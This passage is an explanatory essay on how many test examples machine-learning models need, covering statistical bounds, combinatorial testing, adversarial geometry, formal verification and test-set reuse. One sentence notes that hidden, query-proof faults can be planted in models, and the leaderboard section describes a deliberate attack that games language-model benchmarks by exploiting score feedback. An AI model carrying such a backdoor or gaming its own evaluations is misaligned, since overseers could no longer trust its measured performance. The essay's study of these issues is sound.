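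All of these ratios apply when training and testing compete for the same examples. A developer with a billion examples can hold out 20,000 and lose 0.002% of the training data, which will hardly affect the model. The developer can then make the test set as large as needed for the required margin of error, regardless of the number of parameters.

### Bounding the error without a test set

Calculating the error rate from the training data would let a developer keep every example for training, but Hoeffding's bound can't be applied directly to training error because it requires a model that was fixed before the data arrived. Training chooses parameters that suit the training examples, so a low training error may partly reflect that choice.

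*Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) describes a standard way around this problem, which is to bound the largest gap between training error and true error across all the functions that training could have produced. If there were K such functions, the developer could divide δ by K in Hoeffding's formula, as a tester does for K subgroups. A model whose parameters can take any value has infinitely many possible functions, so theorists measure the model's flexibility instead of counting functions.

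The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the largest number of inputs for which a model can produce every combination of yes-or-no answers as its parameters vary. A straight line can divide three points on a page in all eight ways if the points are not in a row. No four points allow all sixteen, so the VC dimension of a line in the plane is 3. A linear classifier that decides whether a 784-pixel image is a 7 has a VC dimension of 785, one more than its input dimension. For typical neural networks, the VC dimension grows at least as fast as the number of weights.

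With m training examples and VC dimension d, Kearns gives the gap between training error and true error as at most about

√((d/m) × ln(m/d))

leaving out constants. For the linear classifier and the 60,000 training images of MNIST, this comes to 0.24. If the classifier made no mistakes in training, its true error rate could still be as high as 24%. A network with 13,002 parameters does worse. Taking the number of parameters as a rough value for d, the limit is 58%, which is higher than the error rate of a coin flip.

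For the network with 12 million parameters, d is 200 times the number of training images. The network could therefore fit some sets of 60,000 inputs perfectly, whatever their labels, so the bound cannot exclude any error rate. Reducing the bound to one percentage point would take about 1.4 trillion training images. Testing the finished network directly gives the same margin with about 18,400 images.

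The bound is correct, but it has to cover every setting of the parameters, including those that memorise the training digits and fail on all others. It doesn't account for the fact that training seldom ends at such a setting. Researchers have derived tighter bounds that depend on the size of the weights instead of their number. According to a 2025 lecture at the University of Washington, however, bounds that cover all functions at once may still be unable to explain why deep networks work on new data. The lecture included an example by Nagarajan and Kolter in which a network does well on new inputs but bounds of this kind fail.

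Aviation regulators have a practical interest in guarantees about unseen inputs. In 2020 EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, and Daedalean, a Swiss flight-software start-up, published a joint report on a project that studied how well neural networks perform on inputs outside their training data, using a visual landing system as its example. The follow-up by Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describes a development process in which a low training error does not replace a test. Developers train and compare candidate networks without using the test set, then evaluate the one they have chosen on the test data, examining both its performance guarantees and the cases in which it fails.

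Cima and colleagues add two conditions unrelated to the number of parameters. Developers who evaluate several models on the same test set must control the process carefully, or they may invalidate the guarantees. The system must also check during flight that its inputs still fit the distribution identified during development, because the guarantees for unseen data depend on that fit. Engineers then verify performance again on the aircraft's hardware, because converting a network to run there can change its behaviour. EASA continued to consider the question, and its later project on approving machine learning included a "generalization guarantee" among its tasks.

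### Running every distinct behaviour

A tester may care less about the error rate than about whether the tests have exercised everything the program does. In *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory*, Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues (2024) calculate how many random tests are enough to reach saturation, the point at which further tests run hardly any new code. Their bound uses the same kind of reasoning as the bounds on training error, but it uses the complexity of the program's code.

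The analysis starts with a list of n code elements, such as statements, and a record of which ones each test runs. For a given input distribution, each element runs always, never, or only sometimes, so there are 3^n possible descriptions of the program. After each test, the tester can discard any description that the test contradicts, such as one that classes a statement as never run when the test has just run it.

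Suppose a description is wrong in a way that more than a share ε of random tests would reveal. It survives m tests with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). The chance that any such description survives is at most 3^n times as large. Requiring this to be no more than δ and taking logarithms gives

m ≥ (1/ε) × (n ln 3 + ln(1/δ))

Without the n ln 3 term, this is the formula for a zero-failure test. The extra term is needed to cover all the descriptions at once, and it makes the number of tests grow in proportion to the number of code elements. The formula includes neither the input dimension nor the input distribution, although the distribution must stay fixed during testing.

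Walkinshaw and colleagues' worked example is a small program that classifies triangles by the lengths of their sides. It has 16 blocks of code, one of which can never run. With ε and δ both at 0.1, the bound is 199 tests. When they drew the side lengths at random from 1 to 10, the first three tests eliminated most of the wrong descriptions, but the first equilateral triangle didn't appear until test 112.

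If the lengths ran from 1 to 100 instead, only one random triangle in 10,000 would be equilateral. The bound would still be 199 tests, and they would have about a 2% chance of including one. This is consistent with the bound, which allows the tests to miss behaviour that occurs in less than 10% of runs. To catch the equilateral case, a tester would have to set ε near 0.0001, which would raise the bound to about 200,000 tests.

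To check the bound, the researchers generated random tests for 7,198 Java classes (units of program code) from 110 open-source projects. For each class, they compared a test set of the size given by the bound with one twice as large. Excluding the 4.7% of cases that crashed or ran out of time or memory, doubling the number of tests changed the share of statements run by no more than 10 percentage points in 99.7% of classes. It changed the share of small, deliberately planted faults that the tests detected by less than 10 points in 99.6% of classes.

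The 22 classes where statement coverage changed by more tended to be larger, with a median of 129 statements compared with 14 for the rest. Walkinshaw and colleagues suspect that these classes contain large portions of code that run only under very unusual conditions. The formula gives an upper limit on how often a new test will do something unexpected, but the experiment measured how much code the tests had missed, which can be a lot even if they missed only one rare condition.

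They also tested a self-driving program called TCP in CARLA, a driving simulator where one test can take several minutes. They ran 2,400 simulated drives and calculated a separate bound for each program file, with ε at 0.2. For a traffic-light file with 199 statements, the bound was about 1,105 drives. In all but one of the files they reported, random samples of the calculated size ran the same share of statements as all 2,400 drives. In the remaining file, the difference was one percentage point.

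This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the larger set was often only two or three times the size of the smaller one. Both sets would probably miss code that runs once in 100,000 drives, and they would still agree. Walkinshaw and colleagues acknowledge that larger test sets could give different results. The bound also requires many tests for big programs. With a million statements and ε at 0.1, it requires about 11 million, which is feasible for fast software but not for simulated drives that take minutes each.

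Learned models pose a further difficulty because most of their behaviour is not in the code. A typical digit network performs the same sequence of multiplications and additions on every image, so a single test can run all of its statements, whether it has 13,002 parameters or 12 million. The bound can still help with the ordinary code around a network, such as the code that plans a route or handles traffic lights, but it does not show how many images to test.

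## Theory: why random tests miss corner cases in high-dimensional inputs

An image network runs the same code on every picture, so testing its full range of behavior requires varying the pictures. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with input dimension. Six input variables with ten levels each give 10⁶ combinations, and a tester can run a fast program on all of them. Twenty such variables give 10²⁰ combinations, which would take about 3,200 years to test at a billion tests a second. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) use the 20-variable example in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* and note that most budgets allow only a few hundred tests.

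A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so its input dimension is 3,072. If each value has 256 possible levels, the number of possible images has about 7,400 digits.

Measuring the error rate to within one percentage point takes at most 18,400 random tests, however many combinations of inputs are possible. The number of combinations matters when a tester is looking for rare failures or wants to show that there are none. Suppose that each of 100 unusual conditions, such as low sun, a wet road or a cyclist carrying a ladder, occurs independently in 1% of driving scenes. Any particular three of them coincide in one scene in a million, so a tester needs about 3 million random scenes for a 95% chance of seeing them together. There are 161,700 such triples, and a test set of 10,000 random scenes will contain only about 1% of them. With 1,000 such conditions,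 each triple would be just as rare, but there would be 166 million triples on which the model might fail.

Willers, Sudholt and colleagues at the automotive supplier Bosch write in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020) that capturing corner-case scenes by chance would take a practically impossible amount of driving. Scenes staged to fill this gap belong in a separate test set, because adding them to the main one would mean it no longer follows the input distribution and can't be used to estimate the error rate. Greer argues in *Rethinking Testing of Machine Learned Models* (2022) that the usual focus on average performance discourages developers from looking for corner cases.

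### Covering the space with tests

A tester could try to avoid running every input by assuming that if the model is right on one input, it is also right on all similar ones. Suppose each test settles every input within a distance r, which is a ball of radius r around the tested input. Let the whole input space be a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. Shrinking every length by a factor of r shrinks a d-dimensional volume by r^d, so each small ball fills a share r^d of the space. Covering the space therefore takes at least

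(1/r)^d balls.

With r = 0.1, that is a million balls in six dimensions and 10²⁰ in twenty, the same counts as for ten levels per variable. Larger balls don't help much in high dimensions. A digit image has 784 dimensions, and its space would need about 10³⁶ balls even if each were 90% as wide as the whole space.

The true number is higher because the balls overlap, but it grows no faster than exponentially in d. Suppose we add test points, each more than r from all the earlier ones, until no more can be added. Balls of radius r around these points then cover the space. Because the points are more than r apart, balls of radius r/2 around them don't overlap, and these smaller balls all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + r/2. Comparing volumes shows that there are at most (1 + 2/r)^d points.

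Real images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, so their effective dimension may be much lower than 784. But even if handwritten digits varied in only 15 independent ways, covering that variation to within a radius of 0.1 would take about 10¹⁵ tests.

Exhaustive checking is feasible for a network with a handful of inputs. An engineer at Goodrich, a maker of aircraft fuel systems, had developed a method for this, but the computation it required grew exponentially with the number of inputs. In *Randomized approach to verification of neural networks*, Zakrzewski (2004) therefore studied random tests, because the number required does not depend on the dimension. *Verifying Inverse Model Neural Networks* (Sidrane, Katz and colleagues, 2022) reports that this number was about 10¹⁰, which Zakrzewski judged tractable for a system that runs fast enough. At a million tests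 a second, it would take less than three hours.

The 10¹⁰ comes from the very low failure rates that aviation requires. By the zero-failure formula, 3 billion tests without a failure rule out a failure rate of one in a billion with 95% confidence, and 10¹⁰ do so with more than 99.99%. An image network would need just as many tests, but each would take more work. A fuel-gauge developer can simulate a tank and calculate the sensor readings from it, so the right answer is known in advance. Labelling 10¹⁰ photographs at one per second would take people over 300 years. Sidrane and colleagues make a similar point about manoeuvres such as merging, which can take minutes each. They add that if the tester samples from a distribution that is even slightly wrong, the safety claim no longer holds.

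A weaker claim can be tested with few samples, even when the inputs are images. *SAVER* (2024) examines TaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway from a camera on its wing. The tool needed 381 random samples to check, with 99.9% confidence and a margin of 0.1, whether the aircraft would be within a metre of the centreline at least 90% of the time. Hoeffding's formula gives the same number.

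### Errors close to correct answers

A model with a very low error rate can still fail on inputs close to ordinary ones. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) found this in a deliberately simple setting. A network had to tell whether a point in 500 dimensions was on a sphere of radius 1 or a concentric sphere of radius 1.3. After training on 50 million points, it made no mistakes on 20 million new random ones, so with 95% confidence its error rate was below about 1.5 in 10 million.

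They then searched for mistakes deliberately. They started from a random point and repeatedly moved it in the direction that made the network's answer worse, putting it back on the sphere after every step. On the inner sphere, this search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point. The random tests were much farther from one another than from the nearest error, since even the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

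This happens because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to the equator, whichever point we choose as the north pole. The squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so when there are 500 of them, a single coordinate is rarely large. Each coordinate of a random point approximately follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1/√500, or about 0.045.

Suppose a model misclassifies 1% of the sphere. By a classical theorem, the errors are farthest from the other points on average when they form a cap around a pole. A cap that contains 1% of the sphere starts 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, at a height of 0.10, so a typical point is only about 0.10 from an error. Any other arrangement brings the errors closer on average. In n dimensions, with error rate μ, the greatest possible average distance is approximately

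Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in 10 million increases this distance only from 0.10 to 0.23.

The formula does not include model size. Gilmer and colleagues compared an eight-layer network of 29 million parameters with a much simpler one of about 500,000, and found similar distances to the nearest error at similar error rates. The simpler network makes no mistakes if and only if 500 coefficients calculated from its parameters all lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the coefficients were outside that range, which showed without any testing that errors existed. Yet 20 million random tests found none. The estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰, so random testing would have needed some 3 × 10²⁰ tests for a good chance of finding an error.

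The theorem assumes that the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere and that the model makes at least some mistakes. With an unlimited supply of training points, the simpler network learned all of its coefficients correctly and made no errors. Digit images vary much more in some directions than in others, which allows errors to be farther away. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of MNIST at an average distance of 6.59. For an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance was 1.3. The geometry of the digits therefore doesn't explain why that network's errors were so close.

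*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes the two spheres as under-sampled, which suggests that the small number of training points also matters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the result as a warning about geometry and says it is unlikely to explain failures on real images by itself.

The network's measured error rate is still valid for random points on the spheres. But the experiment is a counterexample to the assumption behind covering, that a network that is correct on one input is also correct on all nearby inputs. This matters if someone deliberately searches for errors, or if the inputs in use differ slightly from the tested ones.

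### Testing combinations of a few factors

The main argument against testing all of these combinations is that most of them don't matter. If a microwave oven fails whenever the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes, one test with both settings will reveal the failure, whatever the other settings are. A single test of 20 factors includes 190 pairs of settings, so a few well-chosen tests can cover all the pairs. This approach is called combinatorial or t-way testing, where t is the number of factors in each combination the tests must cover.

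With 20 factors that are each either off or on, there are 1,048,576 combinations, but eight tests cover every pair of values. In the first test, every factor is off. Each factor is then on in exactly four of the other seven tests, and no two factors follow the same pattern. Four such patterns are:

| Factor | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Test 6 | Test 7 | Test 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
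| A | off | on | on | on | on | off | off | off |
| B | off | on | on | off | off | on | on | off |
| C | off | on | off | on | off | on | off | on |
| D | off | off | off | off | on | on | on | on |

Any two factors are both off in the first test. Each factor is on in four of the other seven tests, so both must be on together in at least one of them. Because the two factors are not on in the same four tests, there is also a test where only the first is on and another where only the second is.

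There are 35 such patterns, so eight tests are enough for up to 35 factors. In general, N tests can cover up to C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉) two-valued factors, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a and ⌈N/2⌉ is N/2 rounded up. Seven tests can cover only 15 factors, so eight is the minimum for 20. Dwyer and Stevens (2022) implement the formula in software in *Covering arrays*. *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays* credits the result to Kleitman and Spencer and, independently, to Katona, and notes that the number of tests needed grows only logarithmically with the number of factors.

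The number of tests grows much faster with t. For factors with ten values each, covering all pairs takes at least 10² tests, and covering all combinations of four takes at least 10⁴. Kuhn and colleagues report that one tool covered all pairs of 20 such factors in 180 tests, and estimate that combinations of four would take about 20,000. Testing every combination of all 20 factors would take 10²⁰ tests.

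The method can therefore replace exhaustive testing only if failures involve few factors. Evidence from ordinary software suggests that they usually do. In a review of medical-device recalls, 109 reports were detailed enough to count the conditions behind each failure. Testing all pairs would have found 97% of these faults, and none involved more than four conditions. In the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered over 70% of documented failures, and none needed more than six. Kuhn and colleagues added 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and found a similar pattern. NIST's *Our Research Program* now puts the limit at six variables across thousands of failure reports.

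Testing only pairs can still miss many faults. On the software that planned operations for NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, testing all pairs found over 80% of two classes of planning faults but only about half of the faults in the planning engine and interfaces. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends covering combinations of four to six factors, but acknowledges that even this can't guarantee finding every defect. The failure reports are also biased toward simpler failures, because a failure that needs eight unusual conditions may never occur during testing or early use, and so may never be reported.

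### Naming the factors of an image or a text

An image has no obvious list of factors to combine. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) uses the dimensions of the input as factors and divides continuous ones into a few values. For a black-and-white digit image of 784 pixels, the formula for two-valued factors gives 13 tests to cover every combination of values for every pair of pixels. But the 13 images would look like noise, so a digit network's results on them would not show how well it reads handwriting.

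Testers can choose meaningful factors instead, such as daylight, weather and the appearance of objects. Willers and colleagues warn that such a list may be incomplete, because a network responds to pixel values and may be sensitive to something no person would think to name. For the same reason, they think it is hardly possible to predict which rare situations will be critical for a network. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes CIT4DNN, which takes its factors from a second network trained to compress images into a few numbers. The tester covers combinations of those numbers and turns them back into images, but the images can be hard to keep meaningful. Other researchers try to cover the activity of a network's neurons.

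Even when testers know that a factor matters, they may miss important values of it. In simulated driving with the Apollo software, *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) found that failures mostly came from combinations of factors and rarely from one extreme factor. In one scenario, the failures occurred at distances of up to 3.29 metres combined with low relative speeds. A tester who tried only 5, 10 and 20 metres would have missed these failures, even after pairing each distance with every speed on the test list.

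In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) measured how much a pairwise test misses when the inputs are a photograph and a question about it. They damaged the photograph in five ways, such as blurring, and the question in five ways, such as typing errors, each at four strengths, which gave 400 combinations for each of 1,500 questions. In one example, a model still correctly answered "black" after a slight blur or after slight changes to the letters of the question, but answered "brown" after both.

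Of the four models, the two most accurate on the undamaged questions were both from the Qwen family. Among the questions these two answered correctly under each kind of damage alone, 26% to 29% were vulnerable, meaning that the model failed them under at least one combination of damage. Even so, fewer than 0.6% of all the combined tests on these questions failed. If the two kinds of damage and their two strengths are treated as four factors, 25 tests are enough to cover every pair of values. These tests found 53% to 57% of the vulnerable questions, compared with about 43% for 25 combinations chosen at random. Trying the strongest damage first found 65% to 68%, and an order learned from the failures of other models found about 80%.

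Pairwise tests did worse here than in the medical-device reports partly because a failure could depend on all four factors at once. Wan and Wang also generated the damage separately at each strength level, so a stronger version could leave alone a word that a weaker one had changed. Even among questions that passed all 25 combinations at maximum strength, 11% to 14% failed under a weaker one. The models are small by current standards, with at most 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may fail at different rates.

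Tests that vary only one or two factors can be enough to estimate average accuracy. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) measured a model's accuracy under one or two changes at a time, such as blur and brightness, and trained a second model to predict it under three or four. With three kinds of change at five strengths each, the tester runs the 90 cases with one or two changes and predicts the 125 with three. Across five tasks, the predicted average accuracy was off by less than 7%, and the method needed 60% to 80% fewer runs of the tested model. The method predicts how often the tested model will be right under a combination of changes, but not which images it will get wrong.

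### Whether an image dataset can be large enough

*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction: Why You Will Never Have Enough Images* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) goes further and argues that test sets of images can't establish a model's accuracy in most domains. It cites a conservative estimate that a camera could capture at least 10⁴⁰⁰ different images of 1,200 by 1,200 pixels. Nobody can list these images and draw from them at random, so developers collect pictures from the web or take their own. These collections may contain too many sunny scenes, for instance, or too many photographs from rich countries.

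Their calculation uses a formula from survey statistics for the expected squared error of a measured accuracy:

E[ρ²] × (N − 1)/n × (1 − n/N) × σ²

Here N is the number of possible images, n is the number in the dataset, and σ² is at most 1/4. ρ is the correlation between the model getting an image right and that image being in the dataset. If ρ is 0.1 and the dataset contains half of all possible images, the expected squared error can be as large as 1/400, the same as for a random sample of 100. Goldman and Tsotsos conclude that if there are 10²⁰ possible images, measuring accuracy to within five percentage points would take 5 × 10¹⁹ of them.

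This conclusion doesn't follow, because a correlation of 0.1 is impossible in a small dataset. By the paper's own bound, the average of ρ² is at most n/(N − n) when the dataset contains less than half of the images. For a billion images out of 10²⁰, this limits ρ to about 0.000003. Putting 0.1 into the formula anyway gives an expected squared error of 250 million, but accuracy is between 0 and 1, so the squared error can't exceed 1.

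For a random sample, the average of ρ² is 1/(N − 1), which cancels the N − 1 in the formula. This leaves almost exactly σ²/n, the ordinary variance of an average, so the variance is practically the same whether there are 10²⁰ possible images or 10⁴⁰⁰. Goldman and Tsotsos accept that random samples give accurate measurements. Their example is a hospital that tests a model on every X-ray it takes in a year. This works for that hospital as long as its X-rays don't change much from year to year. Similarly, a company with cameras already in use could test on a random sample of the images they record.

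A larger dataset doesn't correct a biased selection. One non-random survey of 250,000 people was only as accurate as a random sample of 10. Biased selection would be just as serious a problem if there were only a million possible images, so it is a reason to sample better but does little to show how many images are enough.

### Proofs instead of tests

Goldman and Tsotsos recommend examining how a model makes decisions instead of only measuring its accuracy. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that a malicious developer can hide a fault in a model so that no feasible number of queries will reveal it.

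Formal verification analyses the network's equations to prove a statement about every input in a given range. Many networks are built from units that pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, so each unit has two cases and is linear within each. Sidrane and colleagues give these cases to an optimisation program, together with a model of how the sensor readings arise. They enclose any curves in the sensor model between straight-line segments. The program then looks for the largest possible error in the network's estimate. Because the segments allow slightly more than the real sensors could produce, the result may be too pessimistic, but the true error can't exceed it.

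In a small demonstration, a robot estimates its position in a room from two noisy distance measurements. A proof shows that each coordinate is off by at most 3.96 feet if the noise in both measurements stays within three standard deviations, which happens 99.46% of the time. Random tests could only show the largest error found so far. The same proof method worked on an aircraft fuel gauge.

For a fuel gauge or a robot in a room, engineers can write down which inputs are possible and what the right answer is. The computation needed to prove that a model is right on all those inputs depends on the model's size, but the number of random tests needed for a finished model does not. Each additional unit can double the number of cases a proof must cover. Good solvers rule out most cases without examining each one, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

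A proof that a network recognises every pedestrian needs a mathematical definition of all the images that show a pedestrian, and as of 2026 nobody has one. This is the main obstacle for images, and faster solvers would not remove it. Goldman and Tsotsos note that existing methods generally prove only that the network's answer stays the same when a particular image changes slightly. Such a proof covers one small region around one image, so covering all the images a camera might capture would again take an exponential number of regions.

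## Replication studies: what happens when one test set is used many times

The standard sample-size formula assumes that developers finish a model before they see any test results. In practice, they test a model, change it and test again, often on the same examples for years. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recommends keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the work, because reuse invalidates its statistical guarantees. Few researchers follow this advice, and *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes tuning a model's settings on the test set as common practice.

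### Choosing the best of many models

Suppose 100 digit models all have a true error rate of 4% and make their mistakes independently. On 10,000 test images, their measured error rates vary with a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points. The luckiest of the 100 is typically 2.5 standard deviations better than average, so it appears to misread only 3.5% of digits. It will still misread 4% of new digits, so a developer gains nothing by picking it. With 100,000 test images, luck would lower the best measured error rate by only about 0.15 points instead of 0.5.

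If the developer fixes all k models before seeing any results, the tester can divide δ by k in Hoeffding's formula, as for k subgroups:

n ≥ (ln k + ln(2/δ)) / (2ε²)

A test set needs about 18,400 examples to measure one model to within one point at 95% confidence, 41,500 to measure 100 models, and 87,500 to measure a million. The required size grows so slowly because the chance of a large error in any one measurement falls exponentially with the number of examples.

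### When each model depends on earlier scores

The correction is larger if developers use each result to decide what to try next. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, by Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, describes a system that automatically tests every new version of a model and shows the developer only whether it passed. The paper assumes that the developer's next model depends only on the starting model and the results so far. H tests can produce at most 2^H sequences of passes and fails, so every model the developer might submit could be listed in advance. Dividing δ by 2^H corrects for every model on that list.

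This adds H ln 2 to the numerator of the formula, whereas H fixed models would add only ln H. For 32 models, the added term is 22.2 instead of 3.5. The table shows how many labels are needed for a margin of one point at 99.99% confidence, using the one-sided Hoeffding bound.

| What the developer tests | Cases to cover | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | 46,052 |
| 32 models fixed in advance | 32 | 63,381 |
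| 32 models, each chosen after seeing earlier results | 2³², or about 4.3 billion | 156,956 |

A fresh test set for every model would take about two million labels in total. The developer can use fewer labels by keeping the same test set until a model passes and then replacing it. Until then, every result the developer has seen is a fail, so there is only one possible history of results, and a set of about 63,000 labels is enough for up to 32 attempts.

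Renggli and colleagues' method needs fewer labels when the tester only wants to know whether a new model beats the old one. If the two models give different answers on at most 10% of inputs, 67,000 examples are enough for 32 such comparisons, compared with about 642,000 under the basic method. The tester also only has to label the examples on which the models disagree, about 2,200 for each new version.

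A developer who sees exact scores can learn more about the test set than one who sees only passes and fails. Blum and Hardt described an extreme case in 2015. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and someone submits 2,000 sets of random guesses. About half will score above 50%, by 0.4 percentage points on average. Taking the majority vote of those higher-scoring sets on every question gives a score of about 60%, although the method is still right only half the time on new questions. In general, k submissions can inflate a score on a test of n questions by an amount proportional to √(k/n), so the test set may have to grow in proportion to k to keep the inflation from increasing.

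One defence is to reveal less about the test set. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) presents a method called Thresholdout, which reports the training result unless it differs noticeably from the test result, in which case it reports the test result with random noise added. With this kind of noise, the test set needs to grow only in proportion to √k in the worst case, where k is the number of times it is used.

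### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

By 2019, researchers had spent almost ten years tuning image classifiers on the same two test sets, CIFAR-10 (tiny colour images in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets to find out how much of the reported progress was real.

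The researchers built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 images from the same larger collection as the original, and two of the researchers labelled them. For ImageNet, they collected photographs uploaded to the image site Flickr at around the same time as the originals, and paid online workers to pick out those that showed the right object. The final ImageNet set had 10,000 images.

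Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model's accuracy dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. Both new test sets were large enough to measure accuracy to within about one point, so sampling error can't explain the drop.

The remaining explanations are that developers had fitted their models to the old test images or that the new images were harder. Newer models lost less accuracy than older ones, whereas they should have lost more if fitting were the main cause, because their developers had had longer to tune them. On ImageNet, AlexNet, from 2012, fell by 12.5 points, compared with 10.7 for the best model. The models' rankings hardly changed, and across all the models, each point of improvement on the old test set corresponded to 1.11 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.69 for CIFAR-10.

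Recht and colleagues also showed how easily the difficulty of a test set can change. Each worker saw a grid of 48 candidate images and selected those that belonged to a given class. When the researchers kept the images that workers selected most often, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original ImageNet test. When they matched the selection rates of the original images, accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test. Both sets came from the same pool of photographs and had correct labels. Testing on 100,000 images chosen by either rule would measure accuracy more precisely, but the 14-point gap would remain.

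The experiment doesn't rule out all overfitting to the old test images, because the rankings would also have held if tuning had inflated every model's score by the same amount. Detecting a uniform inflation would take new images drawn at random from exactly the same source as the old ones.

### Kaggle contests

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, randomly divides each test set into a public part, which contestants can use repeatedly to check their scores, and a private part, which determines the winner. In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), Dwork and colleagues cited Kaggle as clear evidence of the danger of reusing a test set, writing that comparing the public and private scores frequently reveals significant overfitting.

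In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They looked most closely at the 34 contests scored by accuracy. In most of these, the average difference between public and private scores was within two percentage points, and was about as likely to favour one as the other. The largest contest had more than 35,000 submissions and nearly 250,000 examples in each of its public and private test sets, and its two sets of scores were almost identical.

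Five contests had larger gaps. In one, the split was not random. Another had about 4,000 test examples, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. The other three had a public or private part with 90 to 209 examples. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting through reuse, but say a reliable recommendation needs broader evidence.

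The study did find some signs of overfitting. In most of the big contests, gaps between public and private scores were larger than chance would produce, especially among the top 10% of submissions. But with such large test sets even a tiny gap is statistically significant, and the effect was typically less than one point of accuracy. The earlier impression of widespread overfitting may have come partly from changes in rank, since a little luck can move contestants many places when hundreds of them have nearly equal scores.

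Small validation sets are riskier. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined automatic searches for the best settings of a learning method and found no overtuning in about 60% of runs. In the rest, further tuning led to settings that did worse on new data than earlier ones. Scoring each setting on several splits of the data, instead of one, greatly reduced the problem.

### Why reuse did so little damage

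Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, propose that the models were too similar for their scores to differ much by chance. They compared 66 ImageNet models and counted two models as agreeing on an image if both were right or both were wrong. On average, pairs agreed on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if models with the same accuracies made their mistakes independently.

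If the 100 digit-recognition models make mistakes independently, any two of them disagree on about 7.7% of images, and the best appears 0.5 points better than it is. If any two disagree on only 2%, the best appears about 0.25 points better than it is. An unusually easy set of images still raises all the scores together, so it gives the developer no reason to prefer one model.

Mania and colleagues calculate how many models' accuracies can be estimated to within one point, at 95% confidence, from the 50,000 images of the usual ImageNet test. Hoeffding's bound gives about 550. An exact calculation for models with 75.6% accuracy gives 257,397, and taking the models' similarity into account raises this about fourfold. These figures are for models fixed in advance. For models that depend on earlier scores, the proof requires a further assumption about how similar all the possible submissions would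 be. On CIFAR-10, an automatic search that used earlier scores still produced very similar models, with an average agreement of about 97.5%.

Blum and Hardt offer another explanation. They designed a leaderboard called the Ladder, which announces a new score only when a submission clearly beats the previous best, so most submissions reveal almost nothing about the test set. They argue that researchers who ignore small improvements and build only on clear ones behave as if they were using a Ladder. Recht and colleagues found little evidence to decide between this explanation and one based on the limited variety of models, and both could be true.

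### Language models and multiple rankings

These studies covered contests and image benchmarks that mostly used one score. Language-model benchmarks often report separate scores for many tasks, so the best model may differ for mathematics, for law and for each weighted average of the two. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that having many possible rankings weakens the Ladder argument, because many more submissions can set a record in at least one of them.

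To track the best scores of k submissions on a fixed number of criteria, the test set needs to grow only in proportion to ln k. But if the number of criteria also grows in proportion to ln k, the required size grows in proportion to √k. For 32,768 submissions, ln k is about 10 and √k is about 181, though each is multiplied by a constant that the theory does not specify.

Allouah and Duchi then attacked four language-model benchmarks with between five and ten criteria. For each question, a submission picked one of two language models at random to answer it, and the final submission combined earlier choices by majority vote. When the leaderboard showed the task scores of every submission that no earlier one had beaten on every task, in 95% of trials the final system came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. When the leaderboard showed only a single overall record, this happened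 in 49% of trials. The attackers made up to 32,768 submissions to exploit the feedback, so the experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary development has this effect.

Companies can also raise their scores by choosing the best of several versions of a model, without learning anything about the questions. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by having people vote for the better of two answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that some companies could test several versions there privately and publish only the best. In a simulation, choosing the best of ten versions raised the top score by about 100 points on the Arena's scale.

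### Test questions in the training data

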